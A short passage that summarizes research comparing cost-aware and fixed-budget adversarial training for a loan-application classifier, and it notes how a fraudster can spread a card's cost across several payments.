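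Kireev and colleagues compared two ways of training a classifier to resist attacks. One assumes the same spending limit for every row, and the other assumes attackers will spend more where they can gain more. On a dataset of home-loan applications, the first gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers and in some settings increased their profit. The second reduced both their success rate and their profit. It also helped against attackers with a fixed budget, so it is the better choice for a defender who does not know the attacker's aim.

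These calculations charge the full cost to each payment. A fraudster who buys a $20 card and uses it for four payments of $15 makes a $40 profit, but a defender who assessed each payment separately would dismiss all four as unprofitable.
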